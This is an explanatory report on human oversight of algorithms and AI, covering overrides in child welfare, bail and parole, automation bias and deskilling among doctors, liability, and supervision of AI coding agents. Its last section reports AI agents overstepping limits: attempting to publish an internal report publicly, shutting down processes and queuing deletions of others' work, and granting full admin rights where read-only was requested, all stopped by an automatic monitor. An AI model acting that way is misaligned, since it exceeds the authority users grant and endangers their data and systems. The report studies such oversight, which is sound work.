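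Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with those of an imaginary policy that investigates every report with a score of 15 or more. They found a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children under that policy and 9 points under the workers' decisions. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the analysis:

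| Share of children whose reports led to an investigation | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap in the workers' decisions hardly changed after the tool arrived. They kept the algorithm from widening it but did not make their own decisions more equal. A smaller gap is not necessarily better for children, since one group may be in more danger than another.

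The tool alone was right more often than the workers in the original analysis (51.0% against 46.5%), but less often in the analysis of the new data (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

The researchers also watched and interviewed the workers. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes one worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to the current report. The tool counted such history, but the worker had a plausible reason to discount it.

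### Why the results differ

The Allegheny studies don't show whether overrides protected children. The trial by Grimon and Mills comes closer, because it measured later injuries. Teams of about five workers discussed each report, and they could consult a risk score for a randomly chosen group of reports. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of reports in both groups. Having the score didn't lead teams to investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in the family.

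For legal and practical reasons, the researchers could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so they estimated how it would have done. They concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have. This conclusion is less certain than the finding that injuries fell, which came from a randomised comparison.

The child welfare workers had more useful information than the judges. They heard about the present danger to the child, while the score relied on the family's past. The bail judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, and the algorithm's formula already included much of that report.

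The Allegheny fault also produced errors that a person could find. If software wrongly counts a family's earlier contacts with the agency as zero, staff can see the mistake in the file. But if an algorithm correctly gives a defendant a 15% risk of missing his court date and he then misses it, his file may have contained no sign that he would. A judge who tries to pick out the low-risk defendants who will miss court will mostly pick the wrong ones.

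The decisions also had different aims. Bail law in that city allows only one, to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, and the algorithm predicts that misconduct. A foster-care score doesn't indicate whether an investigation would help the child now, so a worker can agree that a family's risk is high and still have a good reason not to investigate, for example because the agency has just done so.

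### Parole officers who change the level of supervision

Some overrides change the outcome being predicted. In Georgia, an algorithm recommends how closely officers should supervise each person on parole, and the officers can choose a stricter or more lenient level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 people whose scores were close to the boundary between two levels. When officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, the share of people arrested again within three years was 5 to 8 percentage points lower. More lenient supervision made no significant difference.

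The paper presents this as evidence of good judgement, but stricter supervision might have reduced arrests in a randomly chosen group too. The people who received stricter supervision also differed from the others at the start. They had more past arrests for violence, but they were older and had fewer arrests for drug and property offences, so some of them may have been less likely to return to crime anyway. The estimated effect shrank from 8.0 to 5.2 points as the researchers adjusted for more of these differences, and they could adjust only for what the records contained. The result for lenient overrides may be more useful to the parole service, because it suggests that officers can save effort on some people without much added risk.

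### Designing the power to override

An employer can require a written reason for each override, which discourages careless overrides and gives developers a record to use when they retrain the system. Virginia requires written reasons from the pretrial officers who use its bail risk tool, but Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, found that many officers also influence the result informally. Riley interviewed 74 people, most of them pretrial staff, in Virginia and other states. One officer, for example, counted 20 hours of paid work a week as employment even if the person didn't declare the income, because he thought the employment question was really about how people structure their time.

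He may well have been right, but changing an input is not recorded as an override. Stricter paperwork for overrides could encourage more people to change inputs instead. A short form that separates "the data are wrong" from "the system lacks this information" would be less of a burden and more useful to the developer.

A second person can also review the override. In Allegheny County, supervisors had to document their reasons for waiving a mandatory investigation. They waived it for 21% of the children concerned, according to Cheng and colleagues. Figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues, which cover a shorter period and use the scores that workers actually saw, imply 34%. Although supervisors often waived investigations, the agency still investigated 57% of the reports that the software had marked as mandatory by mistake, and requiring approval may have stopped some good overrides. An employer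 could reserve the second review for cases where the system is very confident, because overriding it then requires the strongest evidence.

Limiting how much experts can change an output works for numbers such as a forecast or a drug dose. A yes-or-no decision can't be changed by a small amount, but an employer could let experts override the system freely where its prediction is uncertain and restrict them elsewhere. Such a rule needs an exception for faulty data. In Allegheny County, some foster-care scores were more than 12 points too low, and a worker who could overrule only mid-range scores would have had to leave those children without an investigation.

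The wording of the output also matters. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. These results fit the idea that recommendations influence judges because they may expect less blame if they follow the advice. A developer who wants experts to use their own judgement could therefore show a risk estimate without a recommendation.

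Experts also need to learn how their overrides turned out. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who committed misconduct. This feedback alone could make judges too strict, because it would leave out the people they jailed needlessly. A court could also tell them how many similar defendants were released and committed no misconduct.

An individual expert's record of overrides takes a long time to become informative. If she was right in 12 of 20 overrides, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so it is unclear whether she is right more than half the time. At first, a hospital or court would learn more by pooling all its experts' overrides and sorting them by reason.

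Public pressure is less effective than feedback at improving how experts use a system's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their earlier behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

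### The power to override in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk AI systems, which include many used in policing, justice and public services. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

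These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as law enforcement and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies and criticises them. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. In his view, the policies then make flawed algorithms look safe and let agencies blame front-line staff for the harm. He proposes that an agency show in advance that using the algorithm is justified and that the planned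 oversight works, and then submit the plan to public review.

The bail study strongly supports Green's doubts about people's ability to overrule systems well. A court could meet a requirement that judges be able to reverse a system's outputs even if most of its judges made decisions worse by doing so. The child protection trial is evidence against generalizing from the bail study, since workers there could ignore the score and children still suffered fewer injuries.

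Another reply is that the power to override protects against rare failures as well as everyday errors. An average over thousands of ordinary cases is a poor measure of its value when a database starts returning zeros. A person may also know something about her own case that isn't in any record, and she needs someone with the authority to act on it. These are good reasons to keep the power, but they don't show that experts use it well in ordinary cases.

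An agency could meet both Green's demand for evidence and Article 14 by testing its staff and the algorithm together before it relies on them. This would be hard for a small agency. The bail study needed tens of thousands of cases and nearly random assignment of judges, and the child protection trial linked agency files to hospital records across a state. Several agencies that use the same tool could share the cost of a trial, though each would still have to check whether its own staff have the time and information that made the overrides work elsewhere.

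## Automation bias, lost skill and liability

An expert's power to overrule an AI system protects people only if she uses it when the system is wrong. She may accept a wrong output because she trusts the system more than the evidence in front of her, which is called automation bias. Regular use of the system may have weakened the skill she needs to notice the mistake. Or she may notice it and go along anyway, because she expects more blame for wrongly overruling the system than for wrongly following it.

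### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had only simulated one. To build trust, they made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

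| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have got right without one.

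The simulated AI was also wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. With 30% of its suggestions wrong, the figures for very experienced radiologists imply an overall accuracy of 71%. If only 5% were wrong, the same figures would imply 80%. But radiologists may trust a system more if it is seldom wrong, which could make them more likely to accept each mistake.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. The study had too few readers to establish that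 experts are immune to automation bias, and the mammography experiment suggests that they are not.

Automation bias can also occur where AI helps overall. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians used written scan reports to classify deposits in neck arteries. With help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, junior physicians made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. But in 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%), they were right without the AI and wrong with it, typically where the report was ambiguous or the case fell between two categories. They may have changed some of these answers on a second reading even without the AI.

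People may defer in this way to any adviser. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor who resists bad advice from one source will also resist it from the other.

### Physicians who saw the outcomes

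Unlike the radiologists, the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) got plenty of feedback that could have exposed wrong suggestions. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians each saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

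The classification was meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever the label. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug was useless because 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
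| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Following the labels also shaped the evidence physicians saw. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones, of whom about 16 and 8 would have recovered. A physician who only counted recoveries would think the drug worked better in the first group. Physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to discover that the drug did nothing, but on average they left only about seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

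In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. An employer would therefore struggle to identify susceptible staff with a questionnaire about these opinions.

The physicians had no patient histories or medical knowledge to check the labels against, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any validation. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification may be reasonable in that position, since doctors learn to follow established protocols. This defends the early decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

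The experiments had no group without labels, so they can't show how much of the error came from the AI labels. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among lay people who were not told that the labels came from AI. The label may therefore matter more than its source, and medical training seems to offer little protection against its influence.

### Colonoscopy when the AI is off

Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial*, report the colonoscopy trial mentioned earlier, in which an AI that marks possible growths on the screen raised the detection of precancerous adenomas from 40.4% to 54.8% of patients. The trial had 685 patients, and the gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 mm, according to Sánchez.

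Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors perform when the AI is off. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about three months before it arrived with those done in the three months afterwards, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the new system.

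| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, but at about six per 100 colonoscopies they were too rare for the study to rule out a change.

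A before-and-after comparison can show that detection fell, but not that AI caused it. To estimate what would have happened without AI, the researchers would have needed similar centres that never received it. Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection.

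Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, as one would expect if their previous three months had been unusually good.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when they used AI during colonoscopy. A doctor who has become less watchful could probably recover faster than one who has forgotten what to look for.

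If the AI did cause the fall, some trials may have overstated its benefit by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had weakened. Comparing only the last two rows of the table would show a gain of 2.9 points with the AI, although both rates are below the original one. A study of US veterans' hospitals avoids this problem because its comparison group never had the AI. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly chosen sites that received the AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites that did not. Weakened skills in the comparison group can't explain the AI's advantage of almost five points. But the study has no record of which procedures used the AI, so it can't show how well doctors at the 42 sites work without it.

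### Attempts to repeat the finding

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

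| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but apparently learned little from it that lasted. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a loss almost as large as the one in the Polish study remains possible.

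The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital whose AI is occasionally unavailable.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, covers three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection in the procedures without AI did not decline, but doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

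A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. In the study, doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. If AI does distract doctors in this way, the harm would be serious, and overall detection rates would not reveal it. However, the Japanese centre did not assign patients at random, and the much larger study of veterans' hospitals found no significant difference in cancer detection.

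### Keeping the skill

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in random order. They also suggest explanations and cognitive forcing as possible remedies. Sánchez proposes that doctors regularly practise without AI and that hospitals audit their unassisted performance, but presents both as ideas to test, since nobody has shown that they preserve skill.

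A hospital's audit would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies from before introducing the AI and another 820 from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each across both periods. A large unit could therefore learn whether its staff as a whole are losing skill, but not which of them are.

Some patients would also be worse off. If AI raises detection by five percentage points, doctors who do 820 colonoscopies without it would find adenomas in about 40 fewer patients. A hospital could instead test its doctors on recorded examinations, so that no patient goes without the AI, but doctors may concentrate harder in a test than in routine work.

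Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. Pedersen and colleagues would give them priority in using AI, because they gained most from it. Jason Dominitz, who led the study of veterans' hospitals, asks whether trainees will instead learn to look for the green boxes the system draws. The Norwegian results can't show whether this happens, because even the inexperienced doctors had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies.

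### Why a doctor may fear disagreeing with AI

An expert who knows the system is wrong may still hesitate to overrule it. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the expert might later have to defend overruling the system, and could find it less risky to agree.

Experiments with mock juries suggest that she has reason to worry. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes research by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. Jurors considered a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed on a scan, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer, from which the patient died. When an AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case sided against the radiologist. Fewer did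 so when the AI had also judged the scan normal, but Bettelheim's article doesn't say how many, so it doesn't show how much difference the AI's warning made.

The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable. A warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again, but how much more depends on how often such warnings are false. In the German screening programme, fewer than one in five of the alerts that radiologists accepted led to a diagnosis of breast cancer. A juror who assumes that the AI is nearly always right will judge a radiologist who rejected an alert too harshly. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they received data on the AI's error rate, though the article doesn't report how many fewer.

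Fear of a lawsuit can also lead doctors to order unnecessary tests. Suppose a follow-up scan does a patient 1 unit of harm, while a missed bleed does 50. The scan is worthwhile if the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 50, or 2%. If the doctor counts the lawsuit she might face over a missed bleed as another 50 units of harm, she will order the scan whenever the chance is above 1%. Patients whose risk is between 1% and 2% would then get scans that do them more harm than good on average. Bernstein expects this kind of defensive medicine, but Sánchez notes that nobody has yet tested whether AI increases it.

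Following the AI gives a doctor only limited legal protection. According to a legal analysis cited by Sánchez, a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if she rejects a right one. Johns Hopkins research reported by Bettelheim found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Work by Bernstein and colleagues suggests that doctors can reduce their legal risk by double-checking the AI's results, if they have time.

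### How a recommendation can shift the blame

If experts fear blame, a recommendation can change their decisions without giving them new information. Albright tested this in the bail study mentioned earlier, using Kentucky decisions from 2011 to 2013. Judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new policy also recommended against requiring defendants with low or moderate risk to pay money bail to leave jail. The risk calculation stayed the same.

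Albright compared these cases with high-risk ones, for which the policy introduced no such recommendation. Decisions without money bail became 50% more common in low- and moderate-risk cases. The policy also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which may have caused part of this rise. Albright estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% gives the 30% to 40% effect reported earlier, which applies to cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

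A second check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, such as past convictions or missed court dates. Judges had little need for an algorithm to see that these people were low-risk, yet the share of decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them.

Albright's explanation is that, if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on the people who designed the recommendation. Suppose a judge considers being blamed for a released defendant's misconduct five times as bad as detaining a defendant. She releases defendants whose risk of misconduct is below 20%. If the recommendation takes away a third of the blame, she will release those whose risk is below 30%, although her opinion of each defendant hasn't changed.

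The data fit this account but don't prove it, because they record judges' decisions but not their fears. Judges may instead have followed the recommendation because they took it as a sign of what the state wanted, or because doing so was easiest. Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website describes the mechanism more cautiously, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

A judge who hears only about her lenient mistakes may be too strict because she fears blame. An AI recommendation that she can partly blame for her mistakes could reduce that fear and make her less strict, but it could also make her accept bad advice that she would otherwise have questioned.

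### Who should answer for an AI's mistakes

Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

The argument for moving liability to developers is strongest for faults that a doctor can't see. A doctor who treats one patient at a time could not have discovered that the first Epic sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The developer can test for such a fault and correct it, and has more reason to do so if it has to pay for the harm.

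There are also good reasons to leave some responsibility with the clinician. She can examine the patient, notice that a record belongs to someone else, and ask for another test. If the law protected her whenever she followed the AI, but not when she overruled it, she would have less reason to make these checks. Albright's results suggest that professionals respond to such incentives. Responsibility for a system is spread among its developer, the hospital and the user, so the patient also benefits from having an identifiable person who must explain the decision.

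A law could divide liability according to who could have prevented the mistake. The developer would be liable for hidden faults and undisclosed error rates, and the doctor for missing warning signs that a competent colleague would have noticed. Courts would still face difficult cases, such as one in which the AI called a subtle shadow harmless. Requiring developers to disclose performance data is easier to defend than a general shield from liability, because the data would help doctors assess alerts and help jurors evaluate the doctor's decision.

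Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and to have a better reason for accepting it than that the system produced it. The record would help a doctor who overruled a false alarm for a good reason. It would also give doctors a reason to check the AI's recommendations, because it would expose those who accepted them without checking.

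## Checking and correcting AI that does whole tasks

A radiologist who sees an AI system's reading of a mammogram accepts or rejects one answer. When a system writes a program, a legal brief or a proof, the expert receives hundreds of small decisions at once, any of which could be wrong. She usually has no finished version of her own to compare with the system's, so she can't simply choose between two answers. Some of these systems, which developers call agents, can also take actions themselves, such as searching files, editing them and running commands.

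Errors can also build up over a long task. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and any mistake spoils the result, the agent succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Agents do better than this when they notice and fix their own mistakes.

The expert can intervene by giving better instructions, approving or refusing individual actions, interrupting the work, reviewing the result, or undoing it afterwards. Each takes time, and she'll only want to use the agent if it saves her more time than she spends intervening.

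### When checking takes longer than doing the work

Suppose a task would take an expert *H* hours by hand. She spends *i* hours instructing an agent and *c* hours checking its work, which is good enough with probability *s*. If it isn't, she throws it away and does the task herself. The agent saves her time on average if

*s* × *H* > *i* + *c*

Suppose a task would take a person five hours, and an agent needs 15 minutes of instruction and has an even chance of success. Using the agent saves time as long as checking its work takes less than two and a quarter hours. An expert who knows the program well might do the same task in two hours, so the agent would save her time only if checking took less than 45 minutes. Experts therefore have less to gain from an agent on work they do quickly, unless they also check faster.

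This may help explain a surprising result from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR (2025) worried that people would conclude that AI tools are not useful in general, even though its other research had found that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours.

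METR began a second study in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the results:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but either could be due to chance. They are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

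For example, if ten tasks each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves eight hours on two of them and nothing on the rest, it cuts the total time by 16%. If a developer withholds those two tasks, the researchers are left with eight on which AI makes no difference.

Developers also found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. The developers' reluctance to give up AI, even for $50 an hour, shows how fully they had accepted it. It is weaker evidence that they worked faster, because METR's first study found that developers' estimates of the time they save can be quite unreliable.

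### Instructions and plans

People still decide most of what an agent should do but leave most of the details to it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and when the work was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out, such as which files to change. Claude Code took about ten actions per instruction on average.

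Claude also rated how expert each person seemed at the task. Novices' instructions typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, while experts' led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the person achieved the goal and firm evidence, such as passing tests, showed it. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%.

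Expertise here means knowledge of the problem more than skill in programming. An accountant who has never used Python may know exactly which rules a script must apply to the accounts, and notice when it mishandles an unusual month-end case. She can check the result without reading the code. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs were verified successes, compared with 29% of those by everyone else.

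The size of the advantage is uncertain, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A person whose session goes smoothly may look more expert than one who struggles with the agent's mistakes. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and economic value, which rules out some other explanations, but it couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

### Approving single actions

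Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop checking what they approve. Programmers who see mostly harmless requests may start to click "yes" without reading them, much as hospital staff may start to ignore alarms that are often false.

Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 97% doesn't by itself show that people are careless, since most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. An automatic check, which uses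 a separate model to assess each action, judged the same commands.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the automatic check caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If either a tester or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone.

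The testers were not risking their own projects, so a programmer at work might read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product it tested. It found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

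In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team users. The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking for permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

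### Interrupting the work

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but they interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, before the change of default:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which they let every action run without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
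| Turns that they interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand and so seldom need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the data don't show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments or how many mistakes they miss. People who dislike the agent may also stop using it, which could explain some of the difference between new and experienced users.

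Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users have to be watching to make such corrections. That is easy in a typical turn, which lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

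An agent can reduce the need for people's constant attention by stopping to ask when it is unsure. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. As with the robots and driverless cars that ask people for help, this only works if the agent recognises when it is unsure.

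People also supervise complicated work less closely. Among businesses that build their own software on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Approving every step of a long task is impractical, yet mistakes in long tasks are the hardest to find afterwards.

### Why an approved plan is not enough

People scrutinise plans more than single commands, so an employer might decide to have experts approve the plan and then leave the agent alone. Three incidents inside Anthropic, which the company describes in its account of the automatic check, show a weakness of this approach:

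- An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead.
- During a long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing system. It had also lined up deletions that would have destroyed other people's work in progress.
- A user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

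The automatic check stopped all three. In the first case, a person who approved the plan would have seen only an upload to an internal drive. The dangerous step came up when the upload failed, which the plan did not cover. In the third, the agent went beyond a limit the user had stated. Approving a plan therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep to the plan's limits, even if nobody intends harm.

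Anthropic chose these incidents to illustrate its check's successes, so they don't show how often agents exceed their instructions or how often the check misses it. In the experiment with testers, the check let 11% of the dangerous commands through. An employer can add a firmer limit by restricting what the agent's account can do. If the account can't assign administrative roles, an attempt to assign one fails even if nobody notices it.

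Employers can also make mistakes easier to reverse, for example by letting a programmer restore yesterday's version of a file, though some actions, such as publishing a secret report, can't be undone. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that businesses had built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible actions such as sending an email to a customer. If agents asked for approval only before those actions, a person would see about one request for every 125 actions and might read it properly. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification, and some actions may be harder to undo than they look. People also have to notice a reversible mistake before they can reverse it.

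### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Someone usually has to decide whether to use an agent's finished work, however closely people supervised the agent. In open-source software, a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official version. A change can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable, for example because it duplicates code the project already has.

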